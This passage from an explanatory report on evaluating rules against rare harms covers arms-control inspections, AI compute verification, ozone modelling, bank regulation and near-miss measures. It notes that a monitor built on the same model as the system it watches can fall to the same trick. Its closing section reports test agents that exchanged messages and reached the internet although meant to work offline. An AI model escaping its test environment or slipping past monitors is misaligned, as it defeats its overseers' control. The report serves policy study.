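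Iraq was an NPT member, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. They reported that all the declared material was in place, which was still true in November 1990. But Iraq was also building secret plants to enrich uranium, and after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it began a crash programme to make a bomb from its reactor fuel. These efforts became known only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In June 1991 a team photographed Iraqi trucks hauling away the large magnets used for enrichment.

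Bressler reports that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and may have been less than a year from a test. The IAEA considers 25 kg enough for a bomb. Most of the 36 kg was imported reactor fuel that the inspectors had been counting all along. Their reports were accurate but did not cover the secret plants or what Iraq intended to do with the fuel.

The IAEA responded by widening what it checked. It had concentrated on verifying the *correctness* of a country's declaration, meaning that nobody was diverting declared material to weapons. From the early 1990s it also tried to verify *completeness*, meaning that there were no hidden sites or stocks. An Additional Protocol, approved in 1997, gave inspectors more powers in the countries that accepted it. Even so, the agency largely missed the Al-Kibar facility in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007.

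UN inspectors under Hans Blix returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere, and they carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no evidence of active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. The US and British governments insisted that Iraq had such weapons, and they invaded in March 2003. An American-led team then searched the occupied country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in 1991 and had none left.

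Iraq had carried out much of its weapons destruction in secret and kept poor records. Inspectors therefore had to list large quantities of old weapons as unaccounted for, and governments that already distrusted Iraq took this as proof that it was hiding them. The inspectors, who had missed a real programme in the 1980s, had trouble persuading anyone that Iraq no longer had one.

### The Soviet Union, North Korea and South Africa

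The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official sponsors. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people.

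In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991 and left convinced that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied everything. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, and two years later American researchers showed that the Sverdlovsk victims had been downwind of a military laboratory. For seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, nobody had found proof of one of the largest treaty violations in history, until an insider revealed it.

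Inspections worked much better in North Korea. In May 1992, North Korea stated in its first declaration to the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel, on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors collected dust and waste from the plant. Separated plutonium produces the element americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores.

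The IAEA asked to inspect both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the NPT, although it did not do so until 2003. The inspectors could show that the declaration was false, but they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992, and the amount remains uncertain.

In South Africa, by contrast, inspectors had to verify an arsenal that no longer existed. The country had built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them by 1991 and joined the NPT that July, but President F. W. de Klerk did not reveal the arsenal until March 1993. By then the government had destroyed the design documents. IAEA inspectors worked through years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant, calculated how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made, and found this consistent with what South Africa had declared. Nobody can reconstruct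 a plant's output to the last kilogram, so this could not prove that no uranium was missing. South Africa's cooperation still made the conclusion credible, because inspectors could question staff and compare records that would have been hard to forge consistently.

### How much three clean inspections prove

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating, and that each inspection misses the cheating 70% of the time. If the misses are independent and an honest country always passes, the probability of cheating after three clean inspections is

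0.2 × 0.7³ / (0.2 × 0.7³ + 0.8) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8%. Even inspections that usually fail are worth having.

This assumes that inspectors visit the places where cheating would occur. If all cheating is at undeclared sites that inspectors never visit, a cheater passes every inspection just as an honest country does, and the probability stays at 20%. The table also includes a case in which half of any cheating would be at undeclared sites.

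| Clean inspections | All cheating at inspected sites | Half at undeclared sites | All at undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 8% | 14% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 11% | 20% |

In the middle column, the probability never falls below about 11%, however many inspections the country passes. Iraq's situation before 1991 was close to the last column, and more visits to its declared reactors would have revealed little. Inspectors in 2002 could go anywhere, so their clean reports deserved much more weight than those from before 1991.

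The probability of cheating falls to 8% only if the three inspections are independent. If one inspection misses the cheating because the country has hidden it well, the next will probably miss it too. In the extreme case, where all three succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as one inspection, and the probability falls to 15%.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same inspections because they started with different priors. A government that was 90% sure of cheating would still be about 76% sure after three clean inspections. Some governments were at least that sure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They erred partly by treating incomplete records as strong evidence of hidden weapons, since a country that had destroyed its weapons without documenting it would also have incomplete records.

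How much doubt to accept is a political choice. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley says neither number came from a technical calculation. If a country had 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a test, three inspections chosen at random would have a 6% chance of catching it, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Seven would have been a much better deterrent to a programme of repeated tests, but would still have missed most single tests. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground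 tests.

### Obeying a treaty and being changed by it

Even perfect inspections would show only whether a country complies. A country can comply fully with a treaty that has no effect on it, as type 1 members of the NPT do. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, so its compliance is weak evidence of the convention's effect.

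A treaty can also restrain a country that breaks it. Iraq had to build its enrichment plants in secret, which is slower and more expensive than building them openly. North Korea left the NPT before it tested a weapon, and its false declaration had given other governments years of warning. Inspectors cannot observe the larger or faster programme that a cheater would have run without the treaty.

A ban may also do harm, because cheating becomes more valuable if rivals disarm and only the cheater has the weapon. The Soviet Union may have found biological weapons more attractive because the United States had renounced them. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of a treaty's success. Members may often break a demanding treaty and still be much safer than they would be under a weak one that everybody obeys.

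*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, concludes that verification is essential for judging whether countries comply, but the meta-analysis found no sign that oversight provisions make treaties more effective. These findings can both be true, because finding out that a country is cheating changes little unless somebody acts on it. Gujarat's factory inspections had the same weakness when a violation carried no penalty.

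### Checking agreements on AI

No agreement between governments yet limits the training of AI models, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might verify compliance with one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task much as the IAEA did after 1991. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared uses of AI computing are what it claims, and that it has no large undeclared ones. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

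Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. If each layer missed a violation 70% of the time, independently of the others, all six would miss it only 12% of the time. But a country that had evaded one layer would probably be trying to evade the others, so the real figure would be higher. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the hardware layers until there is much more research, while the layers that depend on people could start sooner. In the Soviet case, a defector revealed what years of outside observation had not, which supports starting with the layers that depend on people.

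Undeclared sites are again the weak point. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could monitor known chips and track new ones fairly well, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, but that finding chips a country has already hidden is much harder. They measure facilities by the number of Nvidia H100 chips, a common AI processor, that would give the same computing power.

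| Facility size | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 10 megawatts of power use and large cooling equipment that stands out on a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling |

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures apply only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in their data, 4.5 million have no identified corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of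 many of these, leaving about a million unidentified.

Rules against AI research would be harder still to verify than rules against large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. Many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find. Scher lists 28 possible checks, including short-notice searches modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That treaty lets any member demand an inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. This could mean that the threat of inspection has deterred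 cheating or that governments are unwilling to accuse one another.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited in several ways. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) stresses that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, they used neutron readings to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can measure whether an AI model will cause harm.

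Physical material is also easier to account for because it cannot be in two places at once. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the amount of uranium produced with the amount that remained in the declared stock. A developer, however, can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the original unchanged. Even if inspectors watched a developer delete a dangerous model, they could not be sure that no copy survived. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that inspectors can track, which is one reason so many proposals focus on them.

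Access that is good enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit, a problem that Coe and Vaynman describe for arms control in general and Daley applies to AI. Better AI tools for analysing inspection data would help inspectors detect more violations but also infer more secrets, so a country might allow less access. Daley also doubts that governments would have the same reason to accept limits on AI as they had for nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could win, but a country that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rivals.

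In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control agreements let rival states check limits on each other. They argue that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and expect the same for AI. Some of the political work has begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, explores checks based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, though the methods vary in maturity.

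Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors proved that a developer had trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, it would take a separate analysis to show whether the limit reduced the danger. The limit's effect can also change over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. If the amount needed halved every year, a limit that was exactly right at the start would be eight times too high after three years. A country could then comply fully and still train a model with the capability that the limit was meant to prevent.

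## Models of the world without the rule

When a rule leaves no comparison group, evaluators can use known mechanisms to simulate what would have happened without it. They usually run one model twice, with and without the rule, and treat the difference as the rule's effect. They can check the run with the rule against measurements of what happened, but the run without it depends on the model's mechanisms and on assumptions about what people would have done.

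### The ozone layer without regulation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet (UV) radiation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out CFCs. Every country has since ratified it, so there are no non-members to compare with members.

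Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world that never regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and produced 3% more of them every year. Their model linked chemistry, radiation and air circulation, so ozone loss could change temperatures and winds, which in turn affected ozone. The simulated world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, relative to 1980. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air had cooled enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. A projection of past trends, like those in the tobacco studies, would not have shown that collapse.

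The weakest input is the economic assumption about how fast production would have grown. Growth of 3% a year multiplies production by ten over the 78 years from 1987 to 2065, while growth of 1% only doubles it. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* points out that earlier studies of this kind concentrated on impacts late in the century and assumed continued strong growth in emissions. The simulation also removes all regulation of these chemicals, not just the treaty. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and other countries might have acted on their own too, so the treaty's own effect is probably smaller than the simulation's estimate.

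Modeling a shorter period takes less guesswork. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* compares readings from clean-air sites with two models of a world without the protocol. In the models, the UV index at mid-latitudes rises by about 20% from the early 1990s to the time of the study, while the measured daily maximum stayed roughly constant for about 20 years. No high-quality measurements exist from before the early 1990s, so researchers must reconstruct the earlier rise from ozone data.

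Longer chains of mechanisms need more guesswork. Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the damage that UV radiation does to plants. They also assumed growth of 3% a year, according to UKCEH's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century, which could add 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C, including the CFCs' own greenhouse effect.

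A UN panel's review, *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, reports that the carbon estimates have large uncertainties. The direct effect on temperature is also uncertain, because CFCs warm the planet but the ozone loss they cause cools it, and *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* reports that climate models do not reproduce the cooling well. The evidence that regulation protected the ozone layer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevented any particular amount of warming.

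### A breach that scientists found in the air

Governments report their own CFC production. Reported production of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been close to zero since 2006. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) concluded from air samples that someone was probably still making it.

Natural processes destroy roughly one part in 57 of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Between 2002 and 2012 that came to nearly 100,000 tonnes a year, but the amount in the air fell by only about half as much, so new emissions must have replaced the rest. After 2012 the decline slowed by about half, when it should have sped up as old foam ran out of gas to release. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Montzka and colleagues estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000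 (± 5,000).

They then tested other explanations. Changes in air circulation could explain up to half of the apparent increase. But in simulations with constant emissions, the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres did not grow, while the measured difference grew by 50%. Old foam was an unlikely source, because the share of its gas that escapes each year would have had to double in 15 years. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia.

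A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan to find the source. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Too few stations operate near other possible sources to locate the rest. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level, perhaps because the publications prompted the Chinese government and industry to act.

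Compliance with the treaty was briefly worse than its members' reports suggested, but the episode strengthened the case that the treaty works. Production of the chemical apparently rose and then fell, and the atmosphere changed each time as the chemistry predicts. Evaluators rarely see a rule partly fail and then recover.

Measurements have also shown that an assumption in the treaty was wrong. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that negotiators expected only 0.5% of this material to escape. The current figure is about 3.6%, according to MIT, and if it stays there, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state in 2073 instead of 2066.

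Those dates put full recovery about 80 years after the treaty, and the ozone hole itself is a poor guide to progress in the meantime. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the greater loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica is a better early sign. It has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. This measure is useful decades before full recovery because chemists know how chlorine affects ozone.

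### Safer banks, by most measures

Banking crises are also rare, and the risky lending behind them can build up for years. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do) and more assets they could quickly turn into cash.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, modelled the benefit of extra bank capital in 2010. It took the median cost of a crisis from earlier studies, which was 63% of a year's GDP. Cutting the annual probability of a crisis by one percentage point would be worth 0.01 × 63%, or about 0.6% of GDP a year. Estimating how much extra capital reduces that probability was the difficult part, because there had been few crises to learn from.

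Later evaluations mostly measured how resilient banks had become. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the largest economies, evaluated the reforms for banks considered too big to fail. It examined their capital, the debt that authorities can write off if a bank fails, and plans for winding up a large bank. It also estimated how much more cheaply big banks could borrow because lenders expected a rescue. The board concluded that the banks were more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits of the reforms exceeded the costs. It did not claim to have cleanly separated the reforms' effects from those of other changes since 2008. Banks had come through the 2020 pandemic well, but governments had also supported their borrowers.

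The Basel Committee published its own evaluation of the reforms in 2022. It found that capital, leverage and liquidity ratios had improved, as had market-based measures of risk, with little sign that the reforms had reduced lending. The Committee, too, was cautious about how much of the improvement the reforms had caused.

The ratios partly measure compliance, because the rules required banks to raise them. Market prices are more independent, but investors may consider a bank safe because they expect a rescue. Both bodies were also judging reforms they had helped design.

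The bank failures of March 2023 tested the link between these measures and survival. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for about $100 billion more the next, together about 85% of its deposits. The main international liquidity standard assumes that companies withdraw 40% of their ordinary uninsured deposits over 30 days of stress. American regulators had exempted the bank from that standard, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the standard works, but it shows that a run can be much faster than the standard assumes.

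Credit Suisse is a harder case for the reforms, because it was among the large banks they covered. On 15 March, the Swiss authorities confirmed that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later, they arranged a takeover by UBS, with state support, instead of using the plan for winding it up. Extra capital may have limited the damage. But a bank can meet every required ratio and still lose its depositors' confidence, and a model that predicts survival from the ratios alone doesn't account for that risk.

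### Multiplying the chances of failure

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* for accidents too rare to count. They divide the path to an accident into steps, estimate how often each step occurs, and multiply the estimates. The method became well known through a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

Suppose a triggering event, such as a serious attempt to get weapons help from an AI model, occurs 0.1 times a year, and the developer's safeguard fails 10% of the time. The expected number of accidents is

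0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. A new rule then requires an audit that catches most failures of the safeguard before they cause harm. If the audit misses 20% of them, the figure falls to 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 a year, or one accident in 500 years. But if the audit shares the safeguard's blind spots and misses 90%, the figure is 0.009, or one in about 111 years. The rule cuts the risk by 80% in the first case and 10% in the second.

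Evidence for the 20% miss rate can be misleading. If testers try 1,000 attacks and the auditor fails to flag 200, its overall miss rate is 20%. But if the safeguard stops 900 of the attacks, the audit matters only for the other 100. The auditor may have missed 90 of those 100 and 110 of the 900 that the safeguard stopped. The calculation should then use 90% instead of the overall 20%.

The dependence can also be partial. The table assumes that the audit misses every failure from a shared blind spot and 20% of the others.

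| Safeguard failures that come from a shared blind spot | Failures the audit misses | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.002 |
| A quarter | 40% | 0.004 |
| Half | 60% | 0.006 |
| Seven-eighths | 90% | 0.009 |

Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure. Fukushima Daiichi had 13 emergency generators, which would have been ample protection if they failed independently, but the 2011 tsunami disabled nearly all of them at once. AI safeguards could fail together for less visible reasons. If a monitor is built on the same model as the system it watches, the same trick may work on both, and an auditor who borrows the developer's tests will probably overlook the same dangers as the developer.

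In this example the safeguard fails only once a century, so real accidents are too rare to show how dependent the two checks are. Testers can learn more by staging failures. If they found ten attacks that beat the safeguard and ran the audit on each, they would expect it to miss about two in the less dependent case and nine in the more dependent one, a difference that is easy to detect. The result applies to real attacks only if the staged ones resemble them, and testers may overlook some kinds of attack.

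### Risk models for AI

Researchers have begun to build such models for AI. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models divide an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Some inputs are based partly on AI systems' test scores, but many come from expert judgement, including estimates by language models playing experts. The assumptions are easy to inspect and replace. However, the results cannot be more reliable than the judgements used to produce them, and AI-assisted attacks have too short a history to check the results against.

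Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continuously from the behaviour of an AI system in use. They define risk as expected harm,

R = Σ L(ω) p(ω),

where L(ω) is the harm from outcome ω and p(ω) its probability. They divide R among three sources: the system's data, its hardware and its models or algorithms. Their software predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. A surprise leads it to revise its estimates of the three risks, which start from ratings of each component. It can then restrict the component that seems responsible.

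The proposal's mathematical guarantees, such as that risk will stay within a budget, each hold only under stated assumptions. The software does not measure expected harm or the size or probability of possible losses. It infers hidden risk levels from behaviour, so somebody still has to establish that a high rating corresponds to more harm. Banerjee and Raju also caution that behaviour alone may not show how much each source contributes, and they call the three-part division a first approximation. The division leaves out human oversight, outside tools and interactions between AI systems unless an analyst adds them. Many AI rules work through human oversight, so the basic version would evaluate them poorly.

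### A simulated regulator

Even a good model of accidents would need to account for how companies respond to a rule. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, four types of funder, a benchmark maker, news media and a regulator. Each run lasts 40 rounds, with decisions on a monthly scale. In one version, language models play the developers, the funders and the regulator, and in another, all three follow fixed rules. The regulator reacts to public scores, incidents and news coverage, since it cannot see what the developers' models can really do, and it can escalate in steps. In one run, a critical incident caused the leading developer to lose 36 percentage points of market share in a single round, and the regulator ordered an audit five rounds later.

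The main experiment changed the benchmark maker's practice, not a law. It compared public tests with secret ones, which developers cannot study in advance, and measured the gap between a model's score and how well the model served the customers who cared about the skills tested. When language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap on ten of 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three in all ten runs.

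Secrecy could backfire, as it did in the simulation with the test of clinical reasoning. The test mainly rewards knowledge, but each secret test in the simulation weights skills slightly differently from its public version, and this one gave less weight to knowledge and more to general reasoning. Developers were already strong in reasoning because the other benchmarks rewarded it, so scores rose even though the models served customers no better.

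This result depends on the researchers' choices about which skills each benchmark rewards and how far the secret version departs from the public one. When they added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set of benchmarks, the gap for clinical reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules. The two versions of the simulation produced the same direction of change for 12 of 13 benchmarks, but they share a scoring system, so this match cannot show that the scoring is realistic. In a small comparison on another question, the market became more concentrated in one version and less concentrated in the other. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses and write that it "predicts no real market".

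As a next step, they suggest using it to study disclosure laws such as California's SB 53, and audits of voluntary safety commitments. That would require specifying how developers respond when they must disclose more, which is much of what an evaluator of SB 53 wants to find out. Language models could supply the responses, but nobody has shown that they behave like real companies under regulation. The simulation has a single worldwide jurisdiction and no new entrants, so it could not show a rule driving risky work abroad or to a start-up. It also omits developers' internal tests for dangerous capabilities, which are a central part of the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

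A simulation with inaccurate probabilities could still expose a flaw in a rule before legislators pass it. If simulated developers find a way to satisfy an audit without becoming safer, a drafter can check whether the actual text has the same loophole.

### When a modelled counterfactual deserves trust

The ozone models are convincing because several conditions hold together, and AI meets few of them.

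| Condition | Ozone | Banking | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers know how conduct leads to harm | Yes, from chemistry | Partly | Only for some steps |
| They can measure something close to the harm without relying on the regulated parties | Yes, in the air | Partly, from market prices | Rarely |
| They have tested the model against events it was not fitted to | Yes | In a few crises | Hardly at all |
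| They can say what people would have done without the rule | Roughly | Roughly | Only for early steps, such as publishing frameworks |

The second condition may be the easiest to improve. Anyone can sample the air for CFC-11, but AI modellers would need outside evaluators with access to a developer's incident logs and internal tests. The first condition is harder because, unlike the chemistry of chlorine, the ways AI could cause a catastrophe change as models improve.

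A model can still help with a decision when its inputs are this uncertain. Suppose the accident in the audit example would cost $1 billion and the audit costs $3 million a year. Without the audit, the expected loss is $10 million a year, so the audit pays for itself if it prevents more than 30% of accidents. The evaluator then needs to know only whether the audit misses fewer than 70% of the safeguard's failures, not whether it misses 20% or 50%, and a few dozen staged failures might be enough to find out.

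## Near misses, incident reports and other stand-in measures

Staged failures are useful because testers can produce as many as they need. Other events, such as an AI agent leaving its test environment, also happen more often or sooner than catastrophes. An evaluator who measures one of these in place of a rare or delayed harm is using a *stand-in measure*. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint, and cardiologists once drew badly wrong conclusions from one.

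### What makes a stand-in valid

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, hoping to reduce the risk. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether improving this stand-in measure prevented deaths. The researchers first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, more than double the rate among those taking a placebo (26 of 743).

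The extra beats really did predict death, so a correlation with the final harm isn't enough. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had published a stricter condition, that the treatment must affect the final outcome only through the stand-in. For an AI rule, this means

P(harm | stand-in, rule) = P(harm | stand-in).

Prentice's condition for a stand-in measure is that, once an evaluator knows its value, knowing whether the rule applied gives no further information about the chance of harm. Suppose a rule aims to reduce escapes from test environments, and two developers each have five escapes a year, but only one developer is subject to the rule. The condition requires both to have the same chance of causing a catastrophe. It fails if the rule leads the regulated developer to move its riskiest tests to a contractor whose escapes nobody counts. It also fails if the rule improves the security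 of model weights, which lowers the risk without changing the number of escapes.

A single measure rarely captures everything a rule does, so in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early outcomes to predict a late one. They use data on people whose late outcome is already known to estimate a formula that predicts it from the early outcomes. They then apply the formula to the treated and untreated groups in a newer study, where only the early outcomes are available. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

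"The Surrogate Index" combines several short-term outcomes into an index that predicts a long-term one, and tests the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of follow-up. Employment during the first 18 months was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate. The method still needs Prentice's condition to hold for the index, meaning that once the index is known, the long-term outcome doesn't depend on who received the intervention. The prediction formula must also work equally well for the people it was fitted on and the people it is applied to.

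The method can't be used for AI catastrophes because nobody has data on developers that later caused one. An evaluator could use near misses, test results and the time developers take to notice a problem to build an index for a less rare harm, such as serious security breaches. The evaluator would still have to assume that breaches are linked to catastrophes.

### Precursors of a meltdown

Nuclear engineers calculate how frequent events relate to a rare disaster. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has reviewed operating problems at American reactors and estimated how close each came to core damage, in which overheating destroys the fuel.

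The analysts take what went wrong as given and use a risk model of the plant to calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The core is then in danger only if the emergency generators fail, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the staff cannot restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 20. The *conditional core damage probability* is

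0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or 1 in 20,000. If one generator had been out for repair that day and the other had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, the result would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. For a fault that lay undiscovered for months without an accident, the analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that time.

An event counts as a precursor if the figure is at least about one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. Reviews from around 2020 found that precursors had become less frequent over the previous decade, a decline that chance would not readily explain, and that there had been no significant precursors since 2002.

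Precursors occur about ten times a year, so collecting the 46 events needed for a before-and-after comparison would take less than five years. But a simple count treats minor and serious events alike. The 2002 event was the discovery that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The commission's probability estimate for it was about 6 in 1,000, as much as 6,000 events at the lowest threshold combined. Adding up the probabilities would measure risk better than counting events, but a single bad case could then dominate a decade's total, as the largest wars dominate the record of war deaths.

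The probabilities also depend on the risk models, so the number of precursors can change when engineers revise a model, even if the plants stay the same. AI evaluators don't yet have a comparable model. They can list which safeguards failed in an incident and which held, but nobody can credibly calculate how likely the others were to fail.

### Small accidents with different causes

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. Critics object that the two often have different causes. Handrails and protective gloves reduce injuries, for example, but don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel, which led to an explosion that killed 15 people at BP's refinery in Texas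 City in 2005. The refinery had been recording fewer injuries to individual workers before the explosion. An independent panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken those injury figures for evidence that its industrial processes were safe.

Some small events share a cause with a disaster. In 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence at Three Mile Island ended in a partial meltdown. An evaluator should therefore choose near misses that could have developed into the disaster in question.

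Public collections such as the AI Incident Database provide limited evidence about catastrophes because their entries come largely from news reports of harm by AI products, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake scams. A fall in such cases would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broader working definition of incident, which includes events that could have led to harm but did not, and notes that there was still no agreed definition in July 2025.

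### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented near miss of this kind began in OpenAI's tests. In spring and summer 2026, the company was training new research models and testing their hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were. Their team fixed the faults it had found, and testing resumed.

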